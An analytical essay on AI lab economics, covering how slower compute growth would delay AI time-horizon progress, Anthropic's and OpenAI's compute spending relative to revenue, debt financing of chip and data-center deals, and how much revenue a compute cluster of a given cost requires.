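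### What slower growth in compute would do to AI progress

If revenue growth slows, growth in compute will probably slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this would delay AI progress, using time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

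Their model has three steps. First, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, so in the long run they improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. Third, both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these imply that

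> growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute

where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

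They tested the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after they corrected for inefficient training. But the line flattened slightly for the largest models, and when they allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

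The most debatable assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI so fast that progress no longer depends on more chips. If human researchers also contribute to that progress, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, according to a rough calculation with OpenAI's figures. AI that did most of the research itself could change the result much more.

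The paper's dates are outdated because they rely on the 2019–2025 trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. METR has since measured doubling times of roughly three to four months for models released from 2024 on, and OpenAI has changed its spending plans. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates because a forecaster can apply it to any revenue curve.

For example, suppose the labs' compute spending stays at a fixed share of revenue, the split between research and serving doesn't change, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, as in AI 2027. On the constant curve, compute grows 4.2-fold every year. On the decaying curve with d = 0.6, it grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third. By the rule, time horizons in the third year would grow about half as fast as on the constant curve, so a doubling time of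 four months would become eight. Once revenue reached its ceiling, compute would grow only through better chips, and the doubling time would be about 17 months.

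## How much do labs spend on compute for each dollar they earn?

If a lab's ratio of compute spending to revenue stays constant, slower revenue growth slows the growth of its compute spending just as much. The ratio hasn't been constant at either leading lab. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has stayed above its revenue.

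### Anthropic's ratio

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on serving compute in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That is a compute-to-revenue ratio of about 1.5. The training figure came from The Information. Epoch AI inferred the serving figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went on running the models. It called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", but their total of $6.8 billion was close to the $7.3 billion that the company's draft prospectus gives for compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). On revenue of $4.59 billion, the ratio was 1.6.

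Anthropic has reported compute costs for several overlapping periods, so subtracting one total from another gives the cost for most quarters. The table uses ratios from Hindustan Times, half-year totals from Tom's Hardware and nine-month totals from Sacra, a company research service.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38B | $0.94B | 2.5 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79B | $1.4B | 1.8 |
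| Q3 2025 | $1.38B | $2.1B | 1.5 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05B | $2.9B | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | $3.4B | 0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | $5.6B | 0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | $9.9B | 0.58 |

In November 2026 Epoch AI put the last of these compute figures at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and its growth at about 4 times a year. The 2023 spending exceeded Anthropic's 2024 revenue, which was about $386 million based on the 1,089% growth for 2025 reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

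The ratio depends on two things, how much it costs to serve a dollar of revenue and how much of the lab's compute does the serving:

> compute-to-revenue ratio = serving cost per dollar of revenue ÷ share of compute used for serving

Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue and used up to 44% of its compute. Dividing 0.88 by 0.44 gives total compute spending of $2 per dollar of revenue. A year later, the figures were 15 cents and 27%, which gives about 55 cents. Serving costs per dollar of revenue fell about sixfold, but total compute spending per dollar fell less than fourfold because Anthropic moved a larger share of its compute into research, training and internal use.

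Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, lists three ways for a lab to multiply its revenue by ten while only tripling its compute. Its profit margins can rise, the price of compute can rise along with what customers pay, or the lab can use a larger share of its compute for serving. He thinks all three have been happening. At Anthropic, however, the share used for serving fell, at least until mid-2026.

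The ratio fell to 0.48 partly because Anthropic couldn't rent as many chips as it wanted. Its filing describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply everything the company needs.

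Anthropic rented compute at a worse price in the third quarter. About $5 billion of that quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which the company called significantly more expensive than multi-year ones, and its ratio of compute spending to revenue rose for the first time in at least six quarters. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips into 2029, according to Hindustan Times. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole third-quarter compute bill, so it is very unlikely that the company was already paying the full amount.

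The ratio is hard to predict even in the short term. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a projection that Anthropic would spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute that quarter, but it spent 48 cents. Revenue was 6% above Anthropic's $10.9 billion forecast, and compute spending was about 9% below the amount implied by the two projections.

### OpenAI's ratio

OpenAI's accounts aren't public in the same detail. For 2024, Epoch AI's estimates add up to $6.8 billion of compute spending on $3.7 billion of revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion figure comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

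| Year | Revenue | Compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7B | $6.8B | 1.8 |
| 2025 | $13.07B | about $17B | about 1.3 |
| 2026 | about $35B expected | about $50B planned | about 1.4 |

The 2025 compute figure is $50 billion divided by three. If "roughly triple" meant 2.5 times, the 2025 ratio would be 1.5, and if it meant 3.5 times, the ratio would be 1.1. OpenAI's ratio has clearly fallen since 2024, but these numbers are too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell in 2026.

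OpenAI's compute spending per dollar of revenue seems to have fallen for a different reason from Anthropic's. About a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went on serving in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that serving and research used roughly equal amounts of compute in 2025. If the dollars split the same way, serving costs rose from about 49 cents to 64 cents per dollar of revenue, while research and training compute fell from $1.35 to about 64 cents, which accounts for the whole decline. Serving includes the free version of ChatGPT, which brings in no subscription money.

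Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models also distort OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue. Microsoft has long run the models on its own servers, and OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Those sales added to OpenAI's revenue without adding to its compute bill. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue, which would raise its ratio slightly even if nothing else changed.

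If Anthropic's compute spending in the fourth quarter only matches its third, the two labs together would spend about $79 billion on compute in 2026 on expected revenue of about $89 billion, a ratio of 0.88. The financial part of *AI 2027*'s compute forecast implied 0.89 for 2026. Neither lab's own ratio is close to that.

### How fast spending grows compared with revenue

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity changes when another does. For compute and revenue it is

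> elasticity = log(growth factor of compute spending) ÷ log(growth factor of revenue)

At an elasticity of 1, compute spending and revenue grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays fixed. At 0.6, a tenfold rise in revenue goes with a fourfold rise in compute spending. The elasticity compares the two growth rates and doesn't show that one causes the other.

Epoch AI's trends imply an elasticity of about 0.6 for Anthropic and 0.9 for OpenAI, but the compute and revenue trends cover different periods. The compute trend for Anthropic starts in 2023 and includes the autumn of 2026, while the revenue trends start when each lab reached a run rate of $1 billion and stop in early 2026. The table adds calculations that use the same period for compute and revenue.

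| Lab and period | Compute spending | Revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Epoch AI's trends | 4× a year | 10× a year | 0.60 |
| Anthropic, with Epoch AI's slower revenue trend | 4× a year | 7× a year | 0.71 |
| Anthropic, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.8× | 12.3× | 0.63 |
| Anthropic, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's trends | 3× a year | 3.4× a year | 0.90 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5× | 3.5× | 0.7 |
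| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | 3× | 2.7× | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 | 7.4× | 9.5× | 0.89 |

The mismatched windows make little difference, since the matched figures over a year or more are 0.63 and 0.89. The elasticity varies more over shorter periods because labs order compute long before they know the demand for it. Anthropic's elasticity from one quarter to the next has been as low as 0.2, in early 2026, when revenue more than doubled and the compute bill rose by about a sixth. Two quarters later it was 1.5.

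### What a fixed ratio gets wrong

A forecaster who knew at the start of 2026 exactly what Anthropic would earn in the next nine months, and who applied the 2025 ratio of compute spending to revenue, would have forecast $53 billion of compute spending. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion. The change in the ratio alone would have made the forecast 2.8 times the actual amount, a larger error than most of those that come from picking the wrong growth rate for a single year.

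Updating the ratio doesn't cure the problem. The second quarter's ratio, applied to third-quarter revenue, gives $8.2 billion, which is 17% too low.

An elasticity does better over long periods. The formula is

> future compute spending = current compute spending × (growth factor of revenue)^elasticity

Starting from Anthropic's third quarter of 2025, an elasticity of 0.6 gives $9.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against an actual $9.9 billion. A fixed ratio gives $25 billion. (This flatters the elasticity a bit, because the trend behind the 0.6 already includes that quarter.)

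The table's projections start from the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year.

| Elasticity | If revenue triples | If revenue grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed ratio) | $118B | $395B |
| 0.9 | $106B | $313B |
| 0.6 | $76B | $157B |

An elasticity of 0.6 can't last indefinitely, because the lab would eventually spend almost nothing on compute relative to its sales. Serving costs are already down to about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so most compute spending is now on research and training. A lab that let this spending shrink relative to revenue every year while a rival didn't would presumably fall behind.

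Anthropic's contracts suggest a higher elasticity than it has had recently. The Tribune reports that the company expects to incur about $448 billion of its $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments before December 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $105 billion a year, or 2.7 times its current spending, and any new contract would add to it. The largest commitments in the draft prospectus were over $160 billion for leasing Google's chips through Broadcom, $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $86 billion for Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies.

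Those payments are mostly fixed, while usage fees made up about 80% of first-half revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). If revenue is lower than expected, the ratio of compute spending to revenue will rise. It was 2.5 in early 2025, when the lab was paying for compute before it had enough customers to cover the bill.

Dividing compute spending by the previous year's revenue, to account for labs ordering compute in advance, gives a fairly stable ratio for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. OpenAI's compute spending was about 4.5 times the previous year's revenue in 2025 and 3.8 times in 2026. Anthropic's was 19 times in 2025, and it will be about 6 times in 2026 if fourth-quarter compute spending matches the third quarter's.

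The amount of computing power a dollar buys also varies. AI 2027 assumed it would grow by a factor of 1.4 each year, but prices rose in 2026. Dwarkesh says short-term rental prices have risen over 40% since February. He also reports that Google is paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly double the short-term price. If prices keep rising, labs could spend as much as forecast but get much less computing power.

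### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so its customers were covering the compute it rented. OpenAI plans to spend about $15 billion more on compute this year than it expects to earn in revenue, not counting salaries. Both labs depend on outsiders to pay for building the machines they will rent next.

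Epoch AI's August 2026 case study traced debt for the program that Anthropic announced when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion. The debt has two parts that work in much the same way, with about $34.5 billion paying for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for the data centers to house them.

AI XPV Platform buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Funds run by the asset manager Apollo lead its lenders, which include Blackstone and several banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so there is always hardware to seize if the payments stop. Around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027.

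The debt comes in three tranches, or slices, with different claims on the money.

| Tranche | Size | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6B | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom's promise; first in line for repayment |
| A2 | $24B | 5.75% | Broadcom's promise; first in line for repayment |
| B | $4.5B | 8.5% | None; repayment only after A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom pays the difference, reportedly up to $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the same $29 billion guarantee by piecing the arrangement together from other companies' filings.

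A2 lenders accept 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for B lenders, because they have Broadcom's promise and are repaid first. On the $24 billion A2 tranche, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because A2 lenders also accept the lower rate for being repaid first.

On the building side, a company called Fluidstack leases data centers from five separate projects and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

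| Project | Computing capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2B | $8.5M |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7B | $8.4M |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3B | $7.7M |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3B | $13.3M |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7B | $13.3M |

Google has promised that if Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, it will either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a one-off payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. The promise covers each lease only once that lease starts, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the conditions on Google's support.

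Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. Lenders put up the money when Anthropic was small, and it has since grown enough to sign much larger leases. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of chips for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. If the payments arrive on time, later lenders will have a record to judge by and may charge less. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) also expresses little concern about the wider boom, because AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment spending.

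### How far one good case goes

The case study clearly shows that lenders will fund a lab's compute before its revenue arrives, but it is weaker evidence that they will lend on the lab's own credit. Epoch AI stresses the B tranche, where investors took on Anthropic's credit risk directly, but that tranche is $4.5 billion of nearly $50 billion. A supplier backs at least part of the rest.

Suppliers can't extend this support indefinitely. If the whole 20-gigawatt platform needed guarantees on the scale of the first deal, Broadcom's maximum exposure would approach $580 billion. The figure should be lower, because the first deal covers more than a gigawatt, the exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays, and lenders may stop asking for so much support. But it would have to be much lower for suppliers to sustain it. Google's own capital spending already exceeds the cash it earns from operations.

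The guarantees and the collateral are also likely to weaken together. If Anthropic stopped paying, the cause would probably be a slump in demand for AI, and in a slump used AI racks would sell for little and Broadcom and Google would earn less from their own AI businesses. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) also notes that delays could be especially costly when the financing depends on several connected deals.

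Some suppliers lend more directly. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three instalments, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic is also a major customer for Amazon's cloud and chips. Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit line that opens as Amazon delivers compute. Sellers commonly lend customers the purchase price, but these loans make the customer's spending a poor measure of what independent investors would support.

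Anthropic was also about the best borrower lenders could have picked, because its revenue surged soon after they committed much of the money. So nobody has yet seen how one of these structures performs when a lab's revenue stalls.

In November 2025, OpenAI expected to burn $14 billion of cash in 2026 and $115 billion in total through 2029, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025). A year later, it forecast a burn of $45 billion for 2026 alone. At that rate, the $130 billion it held at the end of September would last just under three years, or less if the burn keeps growing.

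Its plans point that way. Kim (2026), in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports a memo that OpenAI sent its investors in the spring under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and was planning 30 by 2030. It had identified over 8 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that another 14 were in sight. The memo estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. (OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison.)

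Going from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts in five years means growing by a factor of about 1.7 each year, much slower than the yearly tripling in 2024 and 2025. At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, which is an owner's cost before interest or profit, 30 gigawatts would cost about $255 billion a year. OpenAI seems to have paid more per gigawatt in 2025, when about $17 billion bought an average of perhaps 1.1 gigawatts. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost around $450 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue run rate in November 2026 was $50 billion.

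### Current revenue or expected revenue

Formal models of AI progress often tie compute to current revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which better AI raises revenue, which pays for more compute. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the paper assumes an elasticity of 1 between revenue and new compute. Replacing that 1 with Anthropic's 0.6 would weaken the loop by 40%. The substitution is crude because the paper's elasticity measures only how investment responds to revenue, while the 0.6 also reflects changing prices, late deliveries and new financing.

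Investors' expectations may explain a lab's budget better than its current sales do. Dwarkesh repeats a joke that labs sell AI to convince investors to give them more money for bigger models. On this view, a lab's revenue matters mainly as evidence about its future.

OpenAI's annual compute spending is about half of the revenue it expects the following year. Its compute spending in 2024 was about 52% of the $13 billion it aimed to earn in 2025. Its 2025 spending was about 56% of the $30 billion it then projected for 2026, and its 2026 budget is 48% of the $105 billion it expects in 2027. The ratio of compute spending to revenue in the same year ranged from 1.3 to 1.8. Three data points from one company are weak evidence, and the press reported the $13 billion target only in mid-2025, after the 2024 spending had already happened.

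Anthropic fits this pattern less well. Its 2025 compute spending was about 40% of its highest revenue forecast for 2026. Its 2026 compute spending is on track to be about 23% of the $127 billion in revenue that analysts expect for 2027. Anthropic didn't foresee how fast it would grow and then couldn't get enough chips to keep up, so revenue expectations could rise much faster than spending. Early in the year, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". He has since called compute the company's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances.

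If budgets do follow expectations, a revenue shortfall reduces a lab's budget in two ways, because the lab has less of its own money and investors expect it to earn less later. Lenders can also change their minds quickly. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion, while Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion that month.

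## How much revenue does a cluster of a given size need?

Forecasters can also start with the price of a cluster and work out its required revenue, the yearly revenue at which the cluster pays for itself. If a lab's projected revenue falls far short of that, the lab probably won't get the cluster unless investors cover the difference.

### What a gigawatt costs

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a data center whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a typical US site that a hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. It assumes that all the power comes from the grid at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the yearly running cost. Epoch AI's figures imply that servers and networking account for about $24 billion of the $38 billion, and the building and its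 power connection for the other $14 billion.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a cost of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, or $41 billion per gigawatt, with about a third going to buildings and power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

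Much lower figures usually measure something else. Meta's Hyperion project involves about $30 billion for 2 gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power alone is $13 billion per gigawatt, so the $30 billion probably leaves out most of the chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, convert dollars into gigawatts at $12.5 billion each, the middle of a range they take from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That is close to what a gigawatt costs per year, so they may have treated a yearly cost as a purchase price. (They note Van Nieuwerburgh's higher figure.)

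### From price to required revenue

The owner has to recover the up-front cost while the chips are still useful, plus interest on the money tied up in them. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments can cover both:

> yearly payment = up-front cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 8% over five years, the payment is 25% of the up-front cost. Then:

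> required revenue = (yearly payment + running cost) ÷ share of revenue available for the cluster

A one-gigawatt cluster costs $9.5 billion a year in payments and $0.9 billion to run, a total of $10.4 billion. A $100 billion cluster is about 2.6 gigawatts, so it costs $25 billion a year in payments and $2.4 billion to run, or about $27 billion. A lab that can spend half its revenue on the cluster needs $55 billion of annual revenue.

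| Cluster cost | Power | Yearly cost | Required revenue, 25% share | 50% share | 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10B | 0.26 GW | $2.7B | $11B | $5.5B | $3.7B |
| $100B | 2.6 GW | $27B | $110B | $55B | $37B |
| $1T | 26 GW | $274B | $1.1T | $548B | $365B |

At a 50% share, a lab can afford a cluster that costs about 1.8 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 would support a cluster of about $148 billion, and OpenAI's $50 billion would support one of about $91 billion. Until 2026, the clusters in *Situational Awareness* cost at most a third of a year's revenue, well within this limit. The trillion-dollar cluster needs yearly revenue of about four times the two labs' combined run rate in October. Goldman Sachs forecasts slightly more than that for Anthropic alone in 2030, and New Street Research slightly less.

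These limits apply to a lab that pays for only one cluster. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to pay for a new cluster mostly from revenue growth.

The next table changes the assumptions for the $100 billion cluster.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year life, 8% interest, 50% share | $27B | $55B |
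| 3-year life | $41B | $82B |
| 7-year life | $22B | $43B |
| 5% interest | $25B | $51B |
| 15% interest | $32B | $64B |
| 25% share | $27B | $110B |
| 75% share | $27B | $37B |
| 3-year life, 15% interest, 25% share | $46B | $185B |
| 7-year life, 5% interest, 75% share | $20B | $26B |

The interest rate has the smallest effect on the revenue a cluster needs. Lenders charge 5.75% to 8.5% to finance Anthropic's chips. Even a rate of 15%, which Wachter and Wachter use as the required return on AI investment, raises that revenue by less than a fifth.

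Chip life matters more, and it depends on how quickly better chips arrive. The investor David Cahn made this point in *AI's $600B Question*, published by Sequoia Capital in June 2024. Nvidia had announced a chip with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25% higher price, which is twice the performance per dollar. Anyone renting out the older chip would eventually have to halve the price to compete, and Cahn thought buyers were overestimating what their chips would be worth in three or four years. Rental prices rose in 2026 instead, so older chips have probably kept earning longer than Cahn expected. But a shortage can end, and a five-year life assumes rents hold up for all five years.

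The simple formula also overstates the annual cost of the building, which outlasts the chips. Epoch AI counts 24% of the upfront cost of servers and networking each year but only 13% for the facility, which gives $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt instead of $10.4 billion. On that basis, the $100 billion cluster needs about $45 billion of revenue. Spreading all the costs over five years without interest gives the same figure, but only by coincidence. Epoch AI's figure is the cost to an owner, and a lab that rents also has to pay the owner's profit.

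### Clusters that only train models

A cluster that serves customers brings in money directly. A cluster used only for training earns nothing until the lab sells the resulting model, and selling the model takes more compute. The lab therefore has to pay for the training cluster out of what is left after serving customers and covering its other costs:

> share available for training = 1 − serving cost per dollar of revenue − other costs per dollar of revenue

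The table assumes that salaries, sales and everything else besides compute take 20 cents of each dollar.

| Serving cost per dollar | Lab and period | Share left | Revenue needed for a $100B training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 65% | $42B |
| 60 cents | Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 20% | $137B |
| 64 cents | OpenAI, 2025 | 16% | $171B |
| 88 cents | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | None | No amount is enough |

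Cutting the serving cost from 60 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue more than triples the training cluster that the same revenue can support. At 88 cents, each extra dollar of sales loses money, so a lab can only train models with investors' money. The table somewhat understates Anthropic's costs, because its fees to cloud platforms and other partners alone took at least 17 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026.

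The share left over also has to pay for experiments, which used far more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than the final training runs did. If a lab spends half of what is left on a separate research cluster, it needs twice as much revenue for a cluster of a given size.

A lab can also use its training cluster to serve customers when demand exceeds its capacity. Axios reported in April 2026, for example, that usage limits and outages were holding back Anthropic's paying customers. This would help less in a slump, when the lab most needs the money, because few customers would be waiting.

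### Why published estimates disagree

Investors and economists have made similar calculations for the whole industry. Their estimates of the annual revenue needed per $100 billion of investment range from about $13 billion to about $120 billion.

Cahn's method is the simplest. He started from Nvidia's expected data center sales, which were heading for $150 billion a year, according to TechSpot's *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue*. He doubled that because chips are about half the cost of a data center, including its energy. He then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. This gave a required revenue of $600 billion a year, up from the $200 billion he got with the same method in September 2023. After he subtracted generous guesses of what the big technology companies would earn from AI, the shortfall was $500 billion.

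The $600 billion is what one year's chips must earn over their whole life, contrary to TechSpot's title. Cahn left out interest and any profit for the cloud company that rents out the chips. By his method, $100 billion of investment needs $200 billion of revenue in total, or $40 billion a year for five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown enough to fill a $600 billion gap over five years. That would take $120 billion a year, and the two labs had a combined run rate of about $131 billion by the end of October 2026. But investment has grown too. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will spend $1.09 trillion on capex in 2027. Doubling that for margin, as Cahn did, gives nearly $2.2 trillion, so paying for one year's spending would take about $436 billion of revenue a year for five years. Some of the capex is unrelated to AI, so the true figure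 is lower.

In November 2025, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz used OpenAI's contracts to estimate its future revenue. He added up its commitments to seven suppliers, which came to $1.15 trillion, and guessed how much OpenAI would pay each year. He then treated these payments as the cost of producing OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI projected that its gross margin would rise from 48% in 2025 to 70% in 2029, which means the share of revenue left for compute would fall from 52% to 30%. Dividing each year's payments by that year's share gives the implied revenue.

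| Year | Spending | Share of revenue left for compute | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14B | 52% | $27B |
| 2027 | $50B | 45% | $111B |
| 2028 | $112B | 38% | $295B |
| 2029 | $173B | 30% | $577B |
| 2030 | $295B | 30% | $983B |

From 2029, Tunguz's method limits compute to 30% of revenue, so the $100 billion cluster needs $91 billion of revenue. Gross margin normally excludes research and training compute, but his method includes it, so his numbers describe a very profitable OpenAI rather than one that only breaks even.

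Tunguz also counts hardware purchases in full in the year they are paid for, although he points out that OpenAI would spread the cost over three to five years in its accounts. About $167 billion of the spending he counts for 2030 is for hardware from Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD. Spreading all hardware purchases over five years would reduce OpenAI's 2030 costs from $295 billion to about $187 billion, and the implied revenue from $983 billion to about $620 billion. Tunguz puts his margin of error at 30% to 50%.

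The lowest figure comes from *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a note from J.P. Morgan's asset management arm. The note puts the revenue needed for a 10% return on AI investment at $650 billion a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. According to the bank's November 2025 report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, this revenue has to continue "into perpetuity".

J.P. Morgan raised its estimate of total AI investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the $650 billion is based on an investment of about $5.1 trillion, it is only about $13 billion of revenue a year per $100 billion invested. A 10% return would take $510 billion, leaving $140 billion a year for running the data centers and replacing the chips. That looks much too little when most of the investment is in hardware that lasts around five years.

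Wachter and Wachter instead ask how much more productive AI must have become for the companies' investment to make sense. The five companies spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. If equipment lasts four years and that spending only replaced what wore out, they had $620 billion of equipment. They will have spent about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, enough to increase that stock 2.7-fold after replacing what wears out. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity must also have risen 2.7-fold, or the investment loses money.

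The required return of 15% cancels out of that result, but it affects how much revenue the model implies. Equipment must earn 40% of its value each year, 15% as a return and 25% to cover wear. Under the model's assumption that a third of the sector's output pays for equipment, every $100 billion of equipment must support $120 billion of output a year. Output is less than revenue because it excludes what companies buy from suppliers. The $120 billion figure is high mainly because the other two-thirds of output goes to labor, a much larger share than AI labs need for salaries.

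| Estimate | Revenue a year per $100B invested | What drives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aliaga | about $13B | Revenue lasts forever, with little allowance for new chips |
| Cahn | $40B | No interest, 50% margin |
| Basic formula | $55B | 8% interest, 50% share |
| Tunguz | $91B | Compute takes only 30% of revenue |
| Wachter and Wachter | about $120B | 15% return, equipment gets a third of output |

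The estimates differ mostly because of different assumptions about what share of revenue can go to compute and how long the chips last. They also cover different companies, so a forecaster judging one lab's plans should use the formula with that lab's costs and treat the industry figures as a rough check.

### Paying for revenue that doesn't exist yet

In autumn 2025 the investor Brad Gerstner asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) describes Altman as bristling at the question. He replied that revenue was already well above $13 billion and suggested it could reach $100 billion in 2027.

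His answer is partly convincing because a lab's revenue can reach the required level after the cluster opens. Suppose a lab has $30 billion of revenue, growing by half each year, and puts half of each year's revenue toward a $100 billion cluster. Its revenue is below the required $55 billion in the first two years, so it needs about $17 billion from investors. By the third year its revenue is $68 billion, and half of that covers the cluster's yearly cost. SiliconANGLE's forecast for the whole industry is similar, with nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of revenue, and revenue catching up with spending around 2032.

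Growth is uncertain, but a cluster can be worth building even if it will probably lose money. Suppose the same cluster has a 25% chance of bringing in $200 billion a year and a 75% chance of bringing in $10 billion. Its expected revenue is $57.5 billion a year, slightly more than it needs. An investor with many such bets could reasonably fund it.

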